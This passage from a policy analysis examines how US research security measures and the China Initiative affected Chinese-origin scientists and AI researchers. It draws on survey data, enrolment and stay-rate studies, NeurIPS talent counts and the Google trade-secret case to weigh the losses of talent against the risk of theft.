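Xie and colleagues also analysed an online survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that opposed the China Initiative, ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022. Many respondents were thinking about the initiative at the time, because Lieber's conviction, the dismissal of the charges against Chen and the end of the initiative all fell within those four months.

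In the survey, 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Junior faculty and grant holders were more likely than others to have considered moving abroad.

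This was a convenience sample, made up of people the organisers could reach who chose to answer. Worried scientists had more reason to respond, and the authors accepted that the results probably overstate the fear in the whole group. Although 61% had considered leaving, only a small proportion left.

Among respondents who were asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Research security measures were therefore only one source of fear, and ending the investigations would have left much of that fear in place.

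Avoidance of federal grants is more closely linked to the security measures. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal funding, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. The university prosecutions had mostly concerned disclosure forms, so this avoidance is a chilling effect of the prosecutions.

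Some evidence about behaviour supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Chemistry World reports that applications to NSF fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, and those from Asian American researchers fell by 28%. The comparison begins seven years before the China Initiative, and the Asian American group includes many people with no Chinese ancestry.

Another survey, which did include a comparison group, found that 50.7% of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists, a gap too large for general anxiety about academic life to explain (Lee and Li 2021, reported in Flynn, Glennon and colleagues 2024, *Building a Wall Around Science*).

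### Students who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. They collected CVs from ORCID, a website where researchers post their education and jobs, inferred from names who was ethnically Chinese, and used everyone else as the control group. The comparison allowed for differences between fields, years and the countries where students had taken their previous degrees.

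Flynn and colleagues studied 129,223 people who began science, engineering or medical doctorates between 2008 and 2019, about 24% of whom enrolled in the United States. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enroll there relative to other students, a fall of 15%. Among those from top-ranked universities, the drop was 5.7 points. The researchers estimate very roughly that 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not.

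In a separate sample of 50,890 graduates of American universities, the chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate's first job was in the United States fell after 2016 by 3.6 percentage points, or 4%, relative to other graduates.

Ethnically Chinese students' enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for most of the fall in their US enrolment. They did not become more likely to enrol at universities in China. Better Chinese universities cannot easily explain why students chose Britain or Australia over the United States, so there is good evidence that conditions in the United States pushed new doctoral students away.

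The evidence is weaker for graduates. The share taking jobs in other English-speaking countries rose by less than one percentage point, about a quarter of the fall in the share taking jobs in the US. The rest went to other places, which could include China. Flynn and colleagues found that Indian graduates' stay rates were stable or rising, so a general decline in American job prospects is an unlikely cause. The comparison does not rule out recruitment by Chinese talent programmes, because those programmes were not making offers to Indian graduates.

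Even where something pushed people away from the United States, it may not have been the research security measures. The decline in enrolment began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the shorter visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a sense of hostility in American politics. They found that the decline was concentrated in Republican-leaning states and extended to ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China. They found no sign that visa refusals for Chinese students rose in 2016.

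This explanation fits most of the evidence, but the decline began earlier than even this explanation would suggest. Most doctoral students who enrolled in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, well before Donald Trump won the presidency. Either campaign rhetoric was already putting students off, or part of the decline had another cause.

Flynn and colleagues also compared ethnically Chinese researchers already working in the United States with other researchers who had similar careers. After 2016, the ethnically Chinese researchers' publications fell by 8% relative to the others, and their publications in American journals fell by 11%. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing. These figures come from the May 2025 revision. In the original version, the estimated loss of output was 2 to 6%, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the method. The estimates for students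 barely changed between versions.

The decline in output also appeared among researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of them probably born in America. Few of them could have been considering a return to China, so the appeal of moving there is a poor explanation for their lost output. Some of the loss may have been indirect, because faculty of Chinese origin often recruit students from China and fewer of those students were coming.

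The data end in 2019, so they cover little more than the first year of the China Initiative and predate Proclamation 10043. ORCID users also publish more than other scientists, so the results may not apply to all scientists.

### The effect of the NIH inquiries

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, examined a narrower event, the NIH inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties. They defined the affected group by collaboration instead of ancestry, counting 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with a colleague at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The control group was 78,086 scientists who had worked with partners in other foreign countries but not in China.

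From 2019 to 2021, the group with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to its papers fell by about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inquiries. Interviews with 12 scientists suggested possible reasons for the losses. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had kept their funding but avoided new projects with China, and so lost access to equipment, students and partners.

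The citation figure may reflect a reluctance to cite the affected scientists rather than lower-quality research, and Jia and colleagues could not tell which. Flynn and colleagues found that research teams in China had cut the share of their references that went to American papers, relative to British ones. Scientists with partners in China probably had more readers there, so they may have lost more citations.

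The pandemic may also have contributed to the decline, since it covered two of the three years and Chinese border closures particularly harmed projects with Chinese partners. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was steeper in fields that relied more on NIH money.

Only 28.5% of the scientists with Chinese partners had Asian surnames. Those with Asian surnames lost about as many citations overall as their non-Asian colleagues, but about 7 percentage points more on NIH-funded papers. Working with China seems to have mattered more than ancestry for a scientist's total output, while ancestry made an additional difference to federally funded work. This pattern fits the survey respondents' wish to avoid federal grants.

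Jia and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese partners became more likely than the control group to leave the United States after 2018. This finding comes closest to linking one research security measure to departures. But few scientists moved, and those with Chinese partners were also the most likely to receive attractive offers from China. The comparison with the control group accounts for the general academic job market but not for those offers.

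In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on research in China and found that the average quality of publications fell among researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Their study covers people already in China, so it cannot show whether anyone left the United States. Flynn and colleagues compared researchers in China who relied on American science with others who relied on British science, and found no significant fall in the number of papers by 2019. The two results are compatible, because researchers can publish as much as before with weaker partners. If both are right, the tensions somewhat lowered the quality of research in China while reducing the output of Chinese-origin scientists in America.

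### China's pull and the newer counts

Many scientists were already returning to China before 2018. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who tracked ethnically Chinese authors in highly selective journals. The number moving to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States. Over about the same period, the share of papers in these journals with an author based in China rose from 4% to 27%, so returning became less of a professional sacrifice.

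Returnees also increasingly came from the better-cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States. Between 2003 and 2022, that half's likelihood of returning rose by about 3 percentage points more than the other half's. Chemistry accounted for nearly all of this shift. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. The life sciences had the most departures in Xie's count, but China did not necessarily gain the most from them.

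Stay rates, the share of foreign-born researchers still working in the United States after a given number of years, are less alarming than departure counts. In the early 2000s, more than 90% of Chinese citizens with new US doctorates in science and engineering were still in the country five years later. By 2023 the rate had fallen to about 83%. Flynn and colleagues cite the same figure for Chinese students who graduated in 2012. The two figures may not be defined in exactly the same way, but they suggest that most of the decline occurred among people who graduated well before the China Initiative.

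The Cato Institute found a sharper change in OECD figures on published authors who changed countries between 2012 and 2021. Net flows suddenly reversed, rising for China and falling for the United States. Cato linked the reversal to the China Initiative because the dates coincided, but that evidence has the same weakness as the 75% figure. Fewer arrivals in the United States can also change net flows in the same way as more departures.

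The counts do not yet cover the measures of the second Trump administration, and the study by Ru and colleagues stops in 2022. Yisu Zhou, a professor of public policy at Duke Kunshan University in China, told Times Higher Education for *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that the administration's science policy had "accelerated the exodus". He may well be right, given the visa revocations and the disruption of research funding since 2025. But because disruption affects scientists of every nationality, it will be even harder to isolate the effect of measures aimed at China.

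## AI researchers and the trade-off between security and talent

Most of the evidence on departures covers either the sciences as a whole or the life sciences. AI researchers might behave differently. Chinese companies compete hard for them, but many work for American companies that do not depend on federal grants. Most studies of AI researchers treat those who publish at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference, as a sample of the field's top researchers.

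### Researchers already in the United States

In 2020 the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, published the Global AI Talent Tracker, which recorded the education and employers of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, exactly 100 of the authors were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up the same 100 people six years later and found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three in other countries.

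With a sample of only 100 people, the result is consistent with a true stay rate of roughly 79% to 92%, which means that between about one in twelve and one in five left.

The stay rate can remain high even if departures double. Thirteen of the 100 researchers left over six years, or a little over 2% a year. At half that rate, about 93 would have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang had no earlier group for comparison, so they could not tell whether AI researchers had become more likely to leave.

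There is also no good evidence that AI researchers stayed at a different rate from other scientists. The 83% stay rate for Chinese citizens with recent American doctorates in science and engineering is well within the range for the AI group, although the two groups were at different career stages.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. The rules on federal grants hardly affect the company employees, which may be part of why they stayed, but the data do not record people's reasons. The data also predate the funding bans and university audits of 2026.

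### Researchers who never come

The Talent Tracker's later editions, which follow each year's NeurIPS authors rather than a fixed group, are less reassuring for the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 conference. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series with *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. It showed that China had overtaken the United States as the place where most of these researchers worked.

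| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

These columns are based on different samples. The 2022 edition used a fairly small random sample, while Ma and Yang used 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors for 2025. Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that they took the career histories authors had entered on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, and processed them with AI tools and human checks. If people in one country fill in their profiles more completely than others, the result will be skewed.

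Other counts give somewhat different numbers. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, *The Economist* found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. The size of China's lead is therefore uncertain, but the balance between the two countries shifted toward China by more than 20 points in three years, whichever 2022 figures one uses.

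About half of China's gain came from the growing number of Chinese graduates in the field. If the share of them working in China had stayed at 57%, their larger numbers alone would have raised China's share of the sample by about six points. The rise to 69% added about seven more. American policy could have done little about the growth in Chinese graduates, but it could have affected how many of them came to the United States.

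Ma and Yang also found that people with Chinese first degrees had grown by four percentage points as a share of the American group. This mostly reflects a fall in the American share of all authors sampled, rather than a growing inflow. People with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute figure that KrASIA quotes. If that share then rose to 42%, Chinese-origin researchers in the United States fell from about 18% of all authors sampled to about 14%. Their number may still have grown, because the conference did.

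Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers work in China: jobs are easier to find in its booming AI industry, and tighter visa rules make it harder to reach the United States. They did not measure how much each contributed. The pandemic was probably another reason. Students who would have started American doctorates in 2020 or 2021, when both countries restricted travel, would have been about ready to publish at NeurIPS in 2025.

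A Chinese company can now do leading AI work mostly with people who never left China. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on five papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised the American industry in January 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had returned. That last finding is weak evidence about how many Chinese researchers stay in America, because a sample of a Chinese company's staff leaves out nearly everyone who stayed. The share who never left China is more useful evidence, since it means that keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek.

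The United States can lose more from a lower inflow than from departures. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students start American doctorates each year and 87% of them stay, a gain of 870 researchers. If Flynn and colleagues' estimates for the years after 2016 applied to this group, the 15% fall in enrolment would reduce that gain by 130 researchers a year, and the 4% fall in graduates staying would reduce it by 35. The country also misses out on the teaching and papers that a researcher who leaves after ten years would already have contributed. Lower enrolment is harder to notice than departures because no laboratory loses a member.

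### Why individual researchers moved

A small number of returnees can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin is the best known of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China. After a first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Of the other nine returnees, one also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

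Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. In 2026 Ling Haibin, who created the first plant-identification app, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Neither the timing of these moves nor the jobs point specifically to American security policy as the cause. The chance to run a company, or a large company's AI research, could persuade many people to leave even a country where they felt welcome.

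The dozens of scientists who left the United States and Britain for China in the first half of 2026 cited insufficient funding and a lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who left MIT for Peking University, called returning a "natural choice". He was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing his own doctorate, a step that usually takes eight to ten years.

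Students who have not decided where to work seem to weigh both countries' attractions and risks. At NeurIPS 2025, a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told Nikkei Asia that frontier work was possible in China too. Another, at the University of Florida, found the atmosphere tense but was thinking of applying for permanent residency and working for an American defence company. A doctoral student in Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed and 30% returned. This is only an impression, but if it is roughly right for recent graduates, the 87% figure for the 2019 group is already out of date.

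Pay no longer gives the United States a clear advantage. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described compensation at the leading Chinese companies as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. China has much less success recruiting people who have no ties to it. Ma and Yang's 2025 sample had 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. China therefore still has to staff its AI industry mainly with its own graduates, while the United States can recruit from China and other countries.

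### The theft of Google's AI secrets

The case for excluding Chinese researchers or monitoring them closely depends on four premises: that people illegally take a substantial amount of valuable technology to China, that the measures catch or deter them, that the US loses little talent or can replace it, and that the people excluded would otherwise have helped China.

The best-documented case of AI technology theft involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded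 another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing power.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*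 (2026).

Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

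The ruling matters less for the policy argument than it did for Ding, because a Chinese company with Google's designs could strengthen China's AI industry whatever its founder intended. Military-civil fusion could extend that benefit to China's military. But neither one case nor the FBI's counts of investigations can establish how common such theft is, and undetected thefts never become cases.

### Whether the measures stop theft

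None of the main research security measures was aimed at someone like Ding. He joined Google a year before Proclamation 10043, and the disclosure rules did not cover him as a company engineer. Google itself detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and prosecutors then used an ordinary law against stealing trade secrets.

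Supporters of strict measures can draw a different lesson from the case. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a disorganised employee could copy secrets from one of the world's most capable technology companies for almost a year, a careful one with help from an intelligence service might never be caught. Prosecution also comes too late, after the secrets have been taken. On this view, the only reliable protection is to deny access to anyone who might steal the technology.

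The damage from a single theft could also be very large. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, stole technology designed to detect nuclear missile launches and to help American fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. He received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. It is not clear that any number of additional conference papers would make up for a weakness in missile defence.

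The risk that company secrets will be stolen is the best argument for strictness, and it is strong for jobs with access to those secrets. It is much weaker for university research, where most results are published anyway. Excluding a doctoral student today prevents a theft from a company only if the company would later have hired that student and the student would have stolen something despite its controls. Strict rules may also deter theft, but nobody can count the thefts that people decided against. A rule based on nationality also ignores thieves who are not Chinese.

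### Who would replace them, and where they would go

In AI, the loss of talent seems unlikely to be small or easily replaced. Only 13% of the authors in Ma and Yang's 2025 sample had an American first degree. India is the most obvious alternative source, but its share of the sample fell by two percentage points from 2022, and the share of Indian researchers working in the United States also fell. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against about 500,000 in the United States, according to an article by Ma in *The Washington Post*, summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). The United States could train more of its own students, but those now in high school will not finish doctorates for about a decade.

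Ma concluded that the United States should repeal Proclamation 10043. Sheehan, arguing more broadly for openness, told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of Chinese researchers engage in espionage, but that Chinese researchers as a whole do between a quarter and a third of American AI research. He found it hard to imagine that theft could match a contribution of that size. This comparison is a persuasive argument against a general ban, but it does not settle whether to exclude a smaller group, because people with close ties to military laboratories may contribute less than average or pose a greater risk.

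It is also unclear whether the people excluded would otherwise have helped China. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay there, and one who cannot come may well spend a whole career in China. Most students who turned away from American doctorates after 2016 went to other English-speaking countries, but they did so by choice, and AI jobs in China had become much better by 2025. Excluding researchers can therefore strengthen the Chinese industry it is meant to hold back. Supporters of strict measures can reply that American training makes returnees such as Yang more valuable to China than if they had stayed at home.

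### Rare thefts and many careers

How much the United States gains from admitting Chinese AI students depends heavily on how many stay and on how much harm the most serious thefts do. Suppose it admits 1,000 students. Each one who stays adds one career to American research, and each one who returns subtracts half a career, to account for the value that American training adds for China. The half is an illustrative assumption. The last two columns of the table show how much harm, in careers, each serious theft would have to do to cancel the whole gain.

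| Share who stay | Net gain, in careers | Harm per theft that cancels the gain, if one of the 1,000 steals | The same, if ten steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 880 | 880 | 88 |
| 87% | 805 | 805 | about 81 |
| 79% | 685 | 685 | about 69 |
| 70% | 550 | 550 | 55 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 25 |

At a stay rate of 87%, the harm from returnees alone is unlikely to outweigh the benefit from those who stay. There are nearly seven stayers for every leaver, so each leaver would have to harm the United States almost seven times as much as each stayer helps it. At a stay rate of 50%, each leaver would only have to do as much harm as each stayer does good. Measures that frighten researchers into leaving therefore weaken the case for admitting them, and could seem to justify further restrictions.

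Theft is harder to include in the calculation because nobody knows how often it happens or how much harm it does. If one student in 1,000 commits a theft that does as much harm as losing 100 careers, the gain at 87% falls from 805 to 705, and admission is still clearly worthwhile. If the theft does as much harm as losing 1,000 careers, the gain becomes a loss of 195. Two people who agree on everything in the table could still disagree about policy because only one of them considers such a harmful theft plausible. The example somewhat favors strict measures because it assumes that exclusion would prevent every theft. If China would get half of the secrets anyway, by hacking or through other employees, each theft would have to be twice as harmful to justify excluding everybody.

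### Narrow and broad measures

Narrow measures do better in this calculation if officials can identify where the risk lies. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students account for half of the expected theft. Excluding only them would lose about 80 careers and prevent, on average, half a theft. At an 87% stay rate, that is worthwhile if a theft does at least as much harm as losing about 160 careers. The threshold for excluding everyone is 805. If officials choose the 100 no better than at random, the advantage disappears. A narrow rule therefore needs evidence that its criteria predict risk. A degree from a particular university is easy to check, but it may be a poor predictor of what someone will do ten years later.

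The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, proposes a version of the narrow approach called "smart openness" in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. It would keep education and fundamental research open by default and apply tighter controls to clearly defined sensitive areas. The institute shares the university associations' view that Americans learn from working with China, and also argues that broad restrictions push research into places that are harder to observe.

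AI has no clear boundary between fundamental and sensitive research. A method for training models more cheaply might appear in a NeurIPS paper, improve a chatbot and later help a military system. Supporters of broad rules can fairly say that a list of sensitive topics would always be out of date. Ding, however, stole chip designs and details of how Google runs its data centres, which the company had never planned to publish. Companies can protect such material by limiting who can open it and monitoring large transfers, and these controls work against employees of any nationality.

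Governments can also penalise whoever receives stolen technology. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions like these may not deter a company with little business outside China, but they do not cause the United States to lose any researchers.

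Sheehan proposes making it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the United States. Under the table's assumptions, each percentage point added to the stay rate is worth 15 careers per 1,000 people admitted.
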